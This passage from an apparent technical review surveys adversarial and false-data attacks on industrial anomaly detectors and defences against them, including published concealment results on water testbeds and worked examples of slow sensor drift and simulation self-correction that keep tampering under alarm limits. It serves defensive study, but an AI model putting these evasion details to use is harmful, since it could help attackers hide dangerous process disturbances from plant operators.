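A made-up example shows the difference between altering images of all parts and altering only those of defective parts. Suppose scores have standard deviation 1 and centre on 0 for good parts and 4 for defective ones, which gives an AUC of 0.998. If the attacker raises the scores of good parts by 3.5 and lowers those of defective parts by 3.5, AUC falls to 0.02. If the attacker alters only the defective parts' scores, AUC falls only to 0.64, but at a threshold that wrongly rejects 1% of good parts, the detection rate still drops from 95% to 3%. The published AUC figures exaggerate the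 reversal, but probably not the practical danger to a production line that uses one of these detectors and where an attacker can edit the images.

PatchGuard held up far better because its training included attacked images. But its AUC on clean MVTec AD images was 0.881, while most undefended detectors reached 0.99 or more. In a factory, that difference would mean more missed defects or discarded good parts every day, even without an attack.

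Some newer inspection systems need only a few reference photographs. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked one that compares each patch of a picture with patches from good parts. In some tests it had only four good parts for comparison. Its anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of patch distances, so an attacker can hide a small scratch by making only the few most unusual patches look ordinary.

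This kind of detector seems hard to attack directly by gradient, because the nearest reference patch can suddenly change as the picture changes, so Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to imitate the distances and followed that network's gradient. With 20 steps and the same limit of 8/255, the attack reversed the ranking of good and defective parts on MVTec AD. Their attacker had full access to the network that turns pictures into patch features, which is a reasonable assumption if an integrator builds its product on a publicly available network.

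### Marks, lamps and lenses

None of those experiments altered a part, a lamp or a lens. An attacker who can't edit the image file has to change what the camera records, so the permitted set is different. A mark covers only a few pixels but can change them a lot. In the linear example, a mark over 1% of the picture covers 100 pixels. Changing each one from mid-grey to black or white, a change of 0.5, moves the score by at most $100\times0.01\times0.5=0.5$. The mark would have to cover 6% of the picture to match the 3 points gained by editing the file. Real models can weight some regions much more heavily than others, so a smaller mark might be enough.

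A brighter lamp raises all pixels together, and if half the weights are positive and half negative, the effects cancel. An attacker using light would therefore need to project a pattern or create a reflection in the right place. Unlike a mark on a single part, a smear or a patterned transparent film on the lens affects every part that passes. A supplier can control the marks, but tampering with the lamp or lens usually requires someone inside the factory.

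*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) likewise separates defences against imperceptible changes from defences against visible patches. Evidence that physical attacks can work comes from other fields. For example, *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers built objects invisible to both the camera and the laser scanner of an autonomous car. A factory's fixed cameras and steady lighting should help an attacker, since a mark has to work from only one angle, but they also make an unexpected mark easier to notice. Finding out which effect is stronger would require printing marks on real parts and running them past a real inspection camera.

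### Readings that have to agree

An attacker who falsifies sensor data has fewer numbers to work with. In a linear model with SWaT's 51 channels, aligned changes have only $\sqrt{51}\approx7$ times the effect of random ones at any one moment. The attacker also rarely controls all the channels. In a water network, pumping stations may be kilometres from the reservoir and have their own controllers, so breaking into one station gives access only to the sensors connected there.

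The readings also have to agree with one another. An attacker who reports a steady level to hide a filling tank has to falsify the inlet flow too, and then the reported flow contradicts the running pump upstream. Each false reading requires another, possibly from a sensor on a controller that the attacker hasn't reached.

For sensor data, then, the permitted set is mostly about which readings can change. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, gave their attacker at most $k$ of the $n$ readings. The detector is an autoencoder that raises an alarm if its average reconstruction error is too large. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to make that error

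$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat{x}_i-(x_i+\delta_i)\bigr)^2$$

small enough to avoid an alarm, where $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction of reading $i$.

In this set-up, the attacker has already disturbed the process, so the detector's correct answer is "under attack" throughout. The attacker falsifies only the values that the controllers report to the supervisory system, where the detector runs, while the controllers keep acting on the real values. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) calls this a split view and distinguishes it from false values that reach the control logic and so change what the plant does.

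### Concealing an attack on a water network

Erba and colleagues used two datasets. One comes from a simulated water distribution network with 43 sensors and 14 attacks. The other comes from WADI, a physical water distribution testbed in Singapore, with 82 sensors and 15 attacks. Before any concealment, the detector flagged 60% of attack readings in the simulated network and 68% in WADI, with a false-positive rate of 1% in both. They compared three ways to hide the attacks:

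- Replay sends old readings from the same time of day.
- The informed attack knows the detector. It repeatedly picks the reading with the largest error and replaces it with a value from that sensor's normal range.
- The learned attack doesn't know the detector. It trains its own autoencoder on normal traffic and uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

When the attacker controlled all 43 simulated sensors, replay cut the detection rate to zero, and each of the other two attacks cut it to 14%. The table shows the detection rate in WADI.

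| Sensors the attacker can falsify | Replay | Informed | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no concealment) | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| All 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| 70 | 55% | 7% | 31% |
| 30 | 89% | 7% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 8% | 32% |
| 4 | 44% | 12% | 27% |
| Those on one controller | 64% | 12% | 36% |

Replaying old readings from 30 sensors made the attack easier to detect, because they contradicted the 52 real ones. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. But in their own results, replaying 70 sensors in WADI, or just four, also lowered the detection rate. Perhaps those four readings showed most of the disturbance and had few obvious links to the rest.

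The result for four sensors is also a best case for the attacker, because the researchers chose the sensors separately for each attack, after seeing which ones the unrestricted attack changed most often. The last row is more realistic, and it is just as bad for the defender if the attacker knows the detector. When the learned attack could read and alter only one controller's data, the detection rate was 45%.

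The learned attack should worry operators more because it needs so little information. In WADI, it cut the detection rate to 24% using only a tenth of the normal recordings. The same method, trained without access to the detector, also worked on two other network designs in the simulated plant, reducing detection from 63% to 12% and from 67% to 18%. Erba and colleagues then ran a live test on WADI with five physical disturbances. The detector caught four of them without concealment and none when they were concealed with either of the two new methods. However, the test covered only five disturbances, and the attacker controlled every sensor.

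A weakness throughout the study is that it uses only the detector to check whether the false readings are consistent with each other. The informed attack keeps each reading in its normal range but doesn't ensure that the combination is physically possible. A separate check, such as a simple water balance, might have caught some of the concealed attacks.

### Later attacks on sensor data

The basic finding also held on SWaT. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes experiments by Zizzo and colleagues in which an attacker hid real attacks from a forecasting detector by falsifying an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors it monitored.

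Later attackers have also started to use physically consistent readings. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), one recent method searches only among these, because detectors that model the links between channels reject readings that break those links. The paper also says that nobody has measured how much a strict conservation law reduces the attacker's options.

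In the attack studied by Chebolu and colleagues, the attacker makes a worn machine look healthy to a maintenance model without setting off the anomaly detector that guards the model's inputs. Erba and colleagues instead study an attacker who hides a disturbance that would otherwise raise an alarm. For example, suppose two pressure sensors normally agree, and the detector checks the difference between their readings while the maintenance model uses the sum. Corrupting one sensor at random changes the difference and raises an alarm, but adding 1 to both readings raises the sum by 2 without changing the difference.

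Chebolu and colleagues turn this into a score for any group of sensors that an attacker might control:

$$\Gamma=\min_{u\cdot b=1}\lVert Jb\rVert.$$

Here $b$ is the attacker's change, $u$ describes how the maintenance prediction responds to it, and $J$ describes how the detector's residual (its measure of disagreement) responds. The score $\Gamma$ is the least evidence the attacker must leave per unit of harm. In the example, $u=(1,1)$ and $J=(1,-1)$, so the change $b=(0.5,0.5)$ shifts the prediction but not the residual, which gives $\Gamma=0$.

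The test used a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels and four models that judge the condition of its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. But when each prediction was paired with one to four channels that an attacker controls, 64.7% of the combinations allowed a small change that shifted the prediction and, to a first approximation, left the detector's output the same. This detector reduced its check to eight numbers. In a version that used all 85 features, no combination allowed such a change.

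Actual attacks succeeded much less often than the 64.7% figure suggests. In a comparison limited to one or two controlled channels, attacks aimed at a particular prediction made 11.9% to 16.9% of cases look healthier than they were, and typically about half of these attacks raised an alarm. Attacks that pushed the prediction as hard as possible and ignored the detector raised an alarm at least 94.8% of the time. An operator can use a gap in the mathematics to decide where to look, but someone still has to try the attack to find out how well it works.

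*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that a detector that forecasts from past data alone could, in practice, detect attacks designed to get past another detector based on a plant model. The attacker hadn't planned for the forecasting detector, so the result may not hold against an attacker who has.

Two studies describe attacks that rely on timing instead of altered values. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, the attacker changes when readings arrive at an intrusion detector, but not the readings themselves. A permitted set that lists only numerical changes would miss this attack. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained a program to make small, well-timed disturbances to a liquid-mixing process, so that the product gets worse and the equipment wears out. Detection rates fell by 17% to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector,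 and by up to 99.95% when the attacker knew everything about it. Because this attack disturbs the process itself, the detector can receive true readings, so the attack can evade a learned detector without an adversarial sample in the strict sense.

### Anomalies, faults, drift and false data

A tank gives an example of each neighbouring problem:

| Case | What happens | Are the readings true? | Is it deliberate? | Right response |
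|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | The tank overflows | Yes | Sometimes | Alarm |
| Sensor fault | The level sensor sticks at 700 mm | No | No | Alarm and repair |
| Drift | A worn pump slowly moves less water | Yes | No | Check the pump, retrain if this is the new normal |
| False data injection | Someone sends a false level | No | Yes | Alarm |
| Adversarial sample | Someone picks false readings that make an overflowing tank look normal to the detector | No | Yes | Alarm, but the detector raises none |

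False data injection and adversarial samples only partly overlap. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) studies attackers who intermittently add disturbances to sensor signals. A disturbance that deceives a controller and sets off the detector is false data but not a successful adversarial sample. A mark on a part can be an adversarial sample even though the camera records it accurately.

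This distinction affects how to read results on SWaT. *SRLR* (2025) sorts the plant's 36 recorded attacks into 19 that tampered with actuators and 17 that tampered with sensor values. The attacks' designers wanted physical effects such as an overflow. Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, used the same recordings to generate 117,960 further attack patterns, also meant to disturb the plant itself. They ran some on the real equipment, where several made tank levels rise and others had no visible effect. A detector that catches all of these attacks can recognise a disturbed plant, but it may still miss the same disturbance if someone falsifies the readings to hide it.

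The shape of the data alone can't show an operator whether someone has falsified it. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) sorts stretches of attack data from three plants into drift, spikes, oscillation, repetition and switching, and deliberately draws no conclusions about intent. Its drift category includes both a falsified sensor offset and a tank level that is really rising. Frozen readings are typical of the attacks in the SWaT dataset, but a stuck sensor also produces them. An operator needs other evidence, such as access logs, readings from a second sensor or an inspection of the tank.

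### Four borderline cases

When glare from a window hides a scratch and the model accepts the part, the error is an ordinary failure because nobody altered the input on purpose. The image would be an adversarial sample if a worker had aimed a lamp to produce the same glare and the permitted set included changes to the lighting, even though the pixels may be identical. If a factory's only goal is to stop bad parts, it should test for glare in either case.

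A replayed recording is harder to classify. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026), an attacker replaces a robot's live camera stream with an earlier one while the robot moves under commands that may have been manipulated. Every frame is genuine, so a model that describes the frame is still correct, but a model that checks whether the robot is working normally now gives the wrong answer. The recording counts as an adversarial sample only for the second model, and only if the permitted set allows the attacker to replace the whole input. *DynaMark* (2025) shows that if an attacker replays every sensor on a machine tool from a period of similar operation, the usual test can't distinguish the replayed data from normal data unless the operator has added a small random signal to the commands and checks for its effect.

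Whether a picture of a sticker over a real defect counts as an adversarial sample depends on what the model has to judge. The part is still defective, so a model that accepts it is wrong, but a human looking at the same picture couldn't see the defect either. It makes sense to count the picture if the factory's rule is to reject parts with anything unexpected on them, because then it contains enough information for the right answer. A small sticker next to a visible defect is a much clearer case. Any person would reject that part, so a model that accepts it because of the sticker has made the kind of mistake the definition describes.

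A false but plausible reading is probably the most common of these problems in a plant. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) explains that false data kept within normal ranges can produce a small reconstruction error, so an autoencoder may raise no alarm. Suppose the normal range for a tank is 500 to 800 mm, an attacker reports 750 mm, and the detector classifies the tank as normal. If the real level is a dangerous 1,000 mm, that classification is wrong and the reading is an adversarial sample. If the real level is 600 mm, "normal" is correct even though someone has tampered with the data. A detector meant to find tampering would be wrong to answer "normal" in either case. If the controller also uses the false reading, it may stop filling the tank too early, and the real level may fall below the normal range a few minutes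 later, making "normal" the wrong answer.

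## Methods for detecting adversarial samples

A detector for adversarial samples examines each input before the plant acts on the model's answer. Most published detectors are for photographs and look for traces that an alteration leaves in the model's outputs, its internal features or the picture itself. A plant can also check whether its readings obey the laws of physics. Many of the results below come from non-adaptive tests, in which the attacker ignored the detector, so they show each detector's best-case performance.

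### Confidence and other outputs

The detection method that needs the least computation checks the probability that a classifier assigns to its chosen answer and raises an alarm if that probability falls below a threshold. It relies on the alteration pushing the input only just over the border between two classes, where the classifier's confidence is low. An attacker can avoid detection by altering the input further, until the classifier assigns a high probability to the wrong class.

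Energy scores use the raw class scores $z_i$ from which the classifier calculates its probabilities:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_i e^{z_i}.$$

Suppose one photograph gets raw scores of 5 for "good" and 1 for "defective", and another gets 2 and −2. The probability of "good" is 98% for both, but the energies are −5.0 and −2.0. A threshold on energy could flag the second photograph, where the evidence for both classes is weak. This assumes that altered photographs get weak scores. Neither signal adds noticeable computing time.

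Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use many more outputs. Their detector uses models like CLIP, which measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. It compares each picture with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other everyday subjects, then reduces the results to 43 numbers, such as the average match for each subject. A small network trained on clean and attacked pictures turns these numbers into a score. The method assumes that an alteration aimed at one wrong answer also disturbs the other matches in a recognisable way.

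The table uses AUC to compare this detector with confidence alone on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets of everyday images. PGD is projected gradient descent, and CW searches for a small change that makes a wrong class score highest by a set margin. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

| Pictures | Attack | Confidence alone | 43-number profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.900 | 0.989 |
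| CIFAR-10 | CW | 0.704 | 0.996 |
| STL-10 | PGD | 0.674 | 0.980 |
| STL-10 | CW | 0.626 | 0.982 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 0.994 | 0.982 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CW | 1.000 | 0.995 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, confidence alone did slightly better than the much more complex method, so a buyer should ask for this comparison before paying for a complex detector. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the profile detector caught 92.85% of PGD images at a 5% false-positive rate. It took about 29 ms per image on a data-centre GPU, compared with 6 ms for confidence alone. A factory would probably also have to replace the phrases about animals and food with phrases about scratches and coatings, and then retest the detector.

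### Distance from normal features

Each layer of a neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. A distance-based detector records the features of many clean pictures and flags any new picture whose features are far from those recorded. The method relies on adversarial pictures having features that are rare among clean ones.

The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how features normally vary together. If clean pictures have mean features $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared distance of a feature vector $v$ is

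$$d^2=(v-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu).$$

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances $d^2$ are about 1 and 20. The second point is suspicious because the two features normally rise and fall together.

Density methods instead estimate how common similar features are among clean pictures, and nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to the few closest clean examples. Both can handle features that form several clusters, which a single mean describes badly. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's timings, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors took less than 0.4 ms longer per picture than using confidence alone. However, the plant needs access to the network's features, which a sealed camera may not provide. These methods also did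 worse when the attacks targeted the detector. On CIFAR-10, four of them had mean AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69, against 0.79 for the profile detector.

A distance detector can also stop working when the manufacturer updates the camera's model, because the new network has different features. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to move a detector from one network to another. Their detector takes features from four depths of a network and learns which relationships between them indicate an attack. When the network changes, the detector keeps what it has learned, and they train only a small adapter that corrects the new network's features using the old network's features for the same picture.

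The tests covered three image collections, three pairs of networks and four adaptive attacks. The old detector without an adapter had a mean AUC of 0.299, so it tended to rate clean pictures as more suspicious than attacked ones. A new detector trained from scratch reached 0.840, and the adapted one 0.877. With only 1% of the training data (420 pictures for CIFAR-10), training from scratch worked better than adapting the old detector. The adapted detector also has to run the old network alongside the new one, and at its fixed threshold it was right only 71% of the time. For a plant, the unadapted detector's failure may matter most, because it means the plant needs to retest the detector after every update to the camera's model.

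### Comparing a picture with a simplified copy

Feature squeezing runs the model on the original image and on a simplified copy, for example one with fewer grey levels or a slight blur. If the two outputs differ by more than a threshold, the detector flags the image as adversarial. The method assumes that the correct output depends on large structures in the image, while the attack depends on fine detail.

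Blurring can reveal the attack on the earlier linear model with 10,000 pixels. The attacker raised a cracked part's score from −2 to 1 by changing every pixel by 0.03 in the direction of its weight. Suppose the blur replaces each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it. Each pixel keeps a ninth of its own change, and the changes from its eight neighbours mostly cancel if the weights' signs are unrelated. The attacker's gain then falls from 3 to about 0.33. If the blur hardly affects the original picture, the score drops to about −1.67 and the model changes its answer, which triggers the alarm.

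Reducing the grey levels doesn't help in this example. Rounding to steps of 0.1 removes the change of 0.03 from about 70% of the pixels but enlarges it to 0.1 in the other 30%, so the average change is still 0.03. Rounding works better on evenly lit areas whose values all lie well away from a rounding boundary.

In the full profile detector, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also compare each picture with three slightly shifted, blurred or re-contrasted copies. Adding this comparison to the basic text matches raised detection of PGD pictures on CIFAR-10 from 74% to 88% at a 5% false-positive rate, the largest gain from any single addition. It also adds the most computation, because the large model has to process four pictures instead of one. Blurring is a particular problem for inspection because it can erase fine detail such as a hairline crack, which would change the model's answer on an untampered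 picture and cause a false alarm.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder, like those in the poisoning tests on SWaT, raises an alarm when it reconstructs an input badly. This requires only one pass through a network that is usually small. The method relies on the network being able to reconstruct only normal inputs, so it fails if an altered input still resembles the training data.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, report results for BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network with hourly data. Most of its attacks hide their effects by replaying or shifting sensor readings, though they were not designed to evade these detectors. On the seven test attacks, an autoencoder flagged 33% of attack hours, and 88% of its alarms were real. It flagged two unconcealed attacks on a reserve pump for their full duration. But on the four best-concealed attacks, none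 of the six conventional detectors, including the autoencoder, flagged more than 36% of any attack's duration.

According to the researchers, the strongest variation in a water network comes from daily demand and pumps switching on and off, which these detectors learn as normal. A moderate false offset is small by comparison, so the autoencoder reproduces it with little error.

### Series of similar queries

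A black-box attacker may have to find a working alteration by trial and error, sending thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. Stateful detection stores a record of past queries and looks for such a series. Blacklight, an established system, flags a picture that shares many small fragments with earlier ones. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a test of how the model's answers change over time:

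1. Coarsen each picture's pixel values, with some secret randomness, and select random strips of pixels.
2. Compare these strips with those from earlier pictures, and group pictures that have many in common.
3. When a group reaches 15 pictures, test whether the model's confidence in the group's first answer follows a pattern over time.

An attack sends the model a series of similar pictures, and the model's confidence follows a pattern across them because each new picture depends on the model's earlier answers. Stills from a fixed camera are also similar, but the detection method assumes that the model's confidence varies randomly from one still to the next.

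The researchers hid the start of five kinds of attack among 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 camera stills. None of these attacks targeted the new method, although one had been designed to evade Blacklight. With a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the averages were:

| Detector | Attack queries caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
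| Blacklight, tuned | 54% | 0% |
| New two-stage method | 100% | 6% |

The paper defines its false-positive rate in two ways, but only the usual definition, the share of harmless queries flagged, fits these numbers. The new method took about 5 ms per query on an ordinary processor and used about 25 MB of memory. It also withstood one adaptive attack.

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from camera stills, which suggests it would also raise them on an inspection line, where successive pictures look alike. The new method should do better there, but 2% of harmless series still failed the test at the threshold Lee and colleagues chose. At that rate, a line that photographs 100,000 near-identical parts a day, or about 6,700 groups of 15, would produce more than 130 false alarms daily. A lens that slowly gets dirty could also make the model's confidence drift and so produce the pattern that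 the test detects.

Stateful detection works only if the attacker experiments on the plant's own system. An attacker who buys the same camera can run all 30,000 trials elsewhere and show the plant's system only the finished adversarial sample.

### A tank balance with imperfect sensors

Physical checks don't require examples of attacks, but they are reliable only if the plant measures every important flow and the attacker can't falsify all the readings involved.

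Take a tank with a floor area $A$ of 1.5 m². Water flows in at 3.0 m³/h and out at 1.2 m³/h, so the tank gains 1.8 m³/h. In ten minutes it gains 0.3 m³, and the level should rise by 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 m, or 200 mm. The check computes the difference between the reported rise and the expected one:

$$r=(h_2-h_1)-\frac{(q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t}{A}.$$

Sensor errors mean that $r$ is rarely exactly zero. Suppose each level reading has a standard error of 2 mm, and each flow meter has a steady error of typically 0.03 m³/h. Over ten minutes, that flow error amounts to 0.005 m³, or 3.3 mm of water in the tank. The two level readings and two flow meters together give

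$$\sigma_r=\sqrt{2^2+2^2+3.3^2+3.3^2}\approx5.5\text{ mm}.$$

An alarm at three standard errors therefore needs a discrepancy of 16.5 mm. If an attacker freezes the reported level, the discrepancy after ten minutes is 200 mm and the check catches it easily. The best interval depends on the attack:

| Interval | Expected rise | Standard error of the check | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3 mm | 2.8 mm | 8.5 mm |
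| 1 minute | 20 mm | 2.9 mm | 8.6 mm |
| 10 minutes | 200 mm | 5.5 mm | 16.5 mm |
| 1 hour | 1,200 mm | 28 mm | 85 mm |

A one-minute check can detect the frozen level, but a one-second check can't because the real level hardly moves in that time. If the attacker instead makes the reported level fall behind the real one by only 1 mm per minute, the discrepancy is 10 mm after ten minutes and 60 mm after an hour, both within the limits. After eight hours, the tank's real level is 480 mm higher than the operators think. Checking over a longer interval doesn't help because the flow meters' steady errors accumulate just as fast as the discrepancy. Better flow meters or a second level measurement would help.

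Even a correct balance causes false alarms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of checks on untampered data exceed three standard errors. A tank that the plant checks every minute would then produce about four false alarms a day.

Energy balances use the same idea. Warming 1 m³ of water per hour by 10 °C takes about 11.6 kW, plus any heat lost. If the readings show a heater using 12 kW but warming this flow by only 5 °C, either a reading is wrong or a lot of heat is escaping. Heat flow depends on the product of water flow and temperature rise, so software that searches only for simple sums of readings won't find this relation.

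### Rules written by engineers, software and language models

An invariant is a relation that holds throughout normal operation. Engineers at SWaT wrote a set of invariants for all six stages of the plant. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), one version ran inside the plant's controllers and another applied the same rules to data from the historian. The version in the controllers should be harder to deceive, because an attacker can't affect it by falsifying data on the way to the historian.

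Software can also find invariants in recorded data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* looks for tank balances and for the normal flow through each running pump. It sets each rule's tolerance at 1.5 times the error that 99.9% of normal readings stay below. An attack counts as covered if more than 1% of its readings break a rule. On SWaT, five such rules covered 12 of the 35 attacks. The nine rules from the poisoning tests covered 20, but they came from looser search criteria that the researchers introduced after the first set had missed the ten-hour disruption, so 20 may be optimistic for a new plant.

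The nine rules would also raise frequent false alarms in live use. About 0.36% of normal rows broke at least one rule, which is about 62 rows a day at one row every five seconds. Coverage also depends on which flows are metered. At WADI, consumers draw unmetered amounts of water, so the software found no reliable tank balance and its rules covered only 3 of 14 attacks.

Adding rules without limit would cause too many false alarms. Umer and colleagues mined more than 4.5 million invariants from seven days of normal operation at SWaT. If each invariant failed by chance in one second out of a million, an average of about 4.5 would fail every second.

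Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues use a language model to build a rule-based detector. The model takes a description of the plant and generates candidate relations between signals. A tool fits each relation to one part of the normal data and tests it on another, and the model revises the relations that fail. The finished detector contains about 20 formulas and runs without the language model. It processed three months of hourly data in 33 ms.

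With Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model, the rules flagged 87% of attack hours in the BATADAL test, while the best conventional detector flagged 35%. The share of alarms that were real was similar (89% for the rules and 90% for the conventional detector). The alarm stayed on for 82% to 99% of each of the four concealed attacks mentioned above. The rules do better because they check relations that normally vary little. For example, a pressure reading might vary by 1 m of water over a day but stay within 0.02 m of a neighbouring sensor's reading. A false offset of 0.3 m would be small compared with the daily variation but 15 times the normal difference between the two sensors.

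The test data are simulated, so physical relations probably hold more exactly than they would in a real plant. The attackers also didn't know these rules. The rules flagged only 19% of an attack that altered a tank-level reading in transit to a controller while the reported level stayed normal. F1 fell by 0.28 when the language model wrote rules from the description alone, without testing them on data.

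Older results for learned invariants look even better, but they come from easier tests. *Learning from Mutants* (2018) reports that an invariant learned with a SWaT simulator detected all 15 recorded attacks on the plant that the simulator could reproduce. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the SWaT attackers usually didn't hide the effects of their attacks.

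### Second sensors and simulations

The simplest defence against the slow attack on the tank is to measure the water level in a second way. An ultrasonic sensor at the top measures the level directly, while a pressure sensor at the bottom measures the weight of the water. At 700 mm the pressure should be about 6.9 kPa. If the top sensor reads 700 mm and the bottom one reads 9.8 kPa, which corresponds to 1,000 mm, one of them is wrong. This comparison works however slowly the attacker moves, because its error doesn't grow with time.

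The sensors have to be independent for this to work. Two sensors on the same controller give little protection if an attacker controls it, because the attacker can change both readings together. Separate cables and controllers are better, and different measuring principles also reduce the chance that one fault affects both sensors. The extra equipment and its calibration add cost.

A plant can also run a simulation alongside the real process, give it the same commands and compare the results. This extends the check to quantities that no balance connects directly. Building the simulation and keeping it up to date takes engineers a lot of work, and small errors accumulate unless it regularly corrects itself with real measurements.

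That correction can help an attacker. Suppose the simulation moves its tank level 10% of the way towards the reported level every minute, and the attacker adds a false 1 mm per minute. The discrepancy $e$ then follows

$$e_{t+1}=0.9\,e_t+1,$$

and settles at 10 mm, however far the reported level drifts from the truth. If the alarm limit is 15 mm, the alarm never sounds. A simulation that never corrects itself would notice the drift eventually, but it would also raise false alarms as its own errors grew. Correcting the simulation with the independent pressure sensor avoids this problem as long as the attacker can't falsify that sensor too.

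### The base-rate problem

Suppose a line inspects 100,000 parts a day, and an attacker has altered 10 of them. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags about 5,000 harmless parts. Even if it catches all 10 attacked ones, only

$$\frac{10}{10+5{,}000}\approx0.2\%$$

of its alarms are real. The table shows how low the false-positive rate has to be for an alarm to mean much.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
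|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |

These figures assume perfect detection and an attack every day, so the real shares would be lower.

Published detectors are often far from the lower rows of the table. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a detection rate of at least 98.8% on ImageNet, but gives only an upper limit of 55% for the false-positive rate on the largest alterations. At that limit, a production line would flag more than half of its parts.

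A plant can use clean data alone to set a detector's threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, as *PhaseNet++* does for sensor readings. The detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does the same for images, for example with a target rate of 2%. On an inspection line, a new lamp or supplier may require a new threshold.

Proving that a detector's false-positive rate is low takes a lot of clean data. If the detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent clean pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). To show a rate below 0.01%, the plant needs about 30,000 clean pictures without a false alarm. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used 1,024 test examples in each evaluation of GraphRectify, so even a perfect result couldn't have shown a rate below about 0.3%.

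Counting alarms by batch can help distinguish an attack from false alarms. Suppose a day's parts arrive in 500 crates of 200, and all 10 attacked parts are in one crate. With a 5% false-positive rate, a normal crate produces about 10 alarms and the attacked one about 19 or 20. If staff investigate every crate with at least 20 alarms, they will check about one normal crate a day and find the attacked crate about half the time. This is far more useful than 5,000 separate alarms, but an attacker could avoid it by spreading the attacked parts over many crates.

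### After an alarm

A detector is useful only if the plant can respond sensibly to a flagged input. If the detector flags a photograph of a part, the line can move that part to a side track and keep running. The times in this table are illustrative assumptions, and a real plant would have to measure its own.

| Response | Time per alarm | Total for 5,000 alarms | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
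| Stop the line | 1 minute | 83 hours | Lost production |
| Photograph the part again under different light | 1 second | 1.4 hours | A mark on the part may work again |
| Measure it with another sensor, such as a laser scanner | 10 seconds | 14 hours | Extra equipment, which may miss some defects |
| Ask a person | 30 seconds | 42 hours | More than five full shifts, and tired inspectors |

The plant cannot stop for every alarm, because the stops would take more than 24 hours a day, and one inspector could not look at every flagged part. It can instead use the quicker checks first. If a second photograph clears 90% of the false alarms, about 500 parts go to the scanner, which takes 1.4 hours to check them. If the scanner clears 90% of those, a person can inspect the remaining 50 or so in about 25 minutes.

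Each check can clear an attacked part by mistake, so it should differ from the one before. If an attacker is editing image files on a compromised computer, a second photograph sent through that computer gives no protection. A flat printed mark won't change the surface height that a laser scanner measures, but the scanner may not detect a discoloured coating. It is safest to treat the part as defective until a check clears it.

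An automatic stop makes sense when continuing could injure someone or ruin a whole batch. However, an attacker who can trigger the alarm at will can then shut down production. Several alarms on parts from the same crate are a better reason to stop than a single flagged part.

Operators of a continuous process cannot set a suspicious input aside, and the time they have to respond depends on the physics of the process. If a tank's real level is 300 mm below the rim and rising by 20 mm per minute, they have 15 minutes before it overflows. Comparing the level reading with the pressure sensor takes seconds, and someone can walk to the tank and read a gauge in perhaps five minutes. It helps if the alarm shows where to look. In all of Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues' sessions with Claude Opus 5.5, the rule that flagged each detected test attack involved the component under attack. If the pressure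 sensor also indicates a high level, or nobody can reach the gauge in time, closing the inlet is usually safer than waiting, provided the upstream equipment can handle the sudden stop.

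## Detection against an attacker who knows the detector

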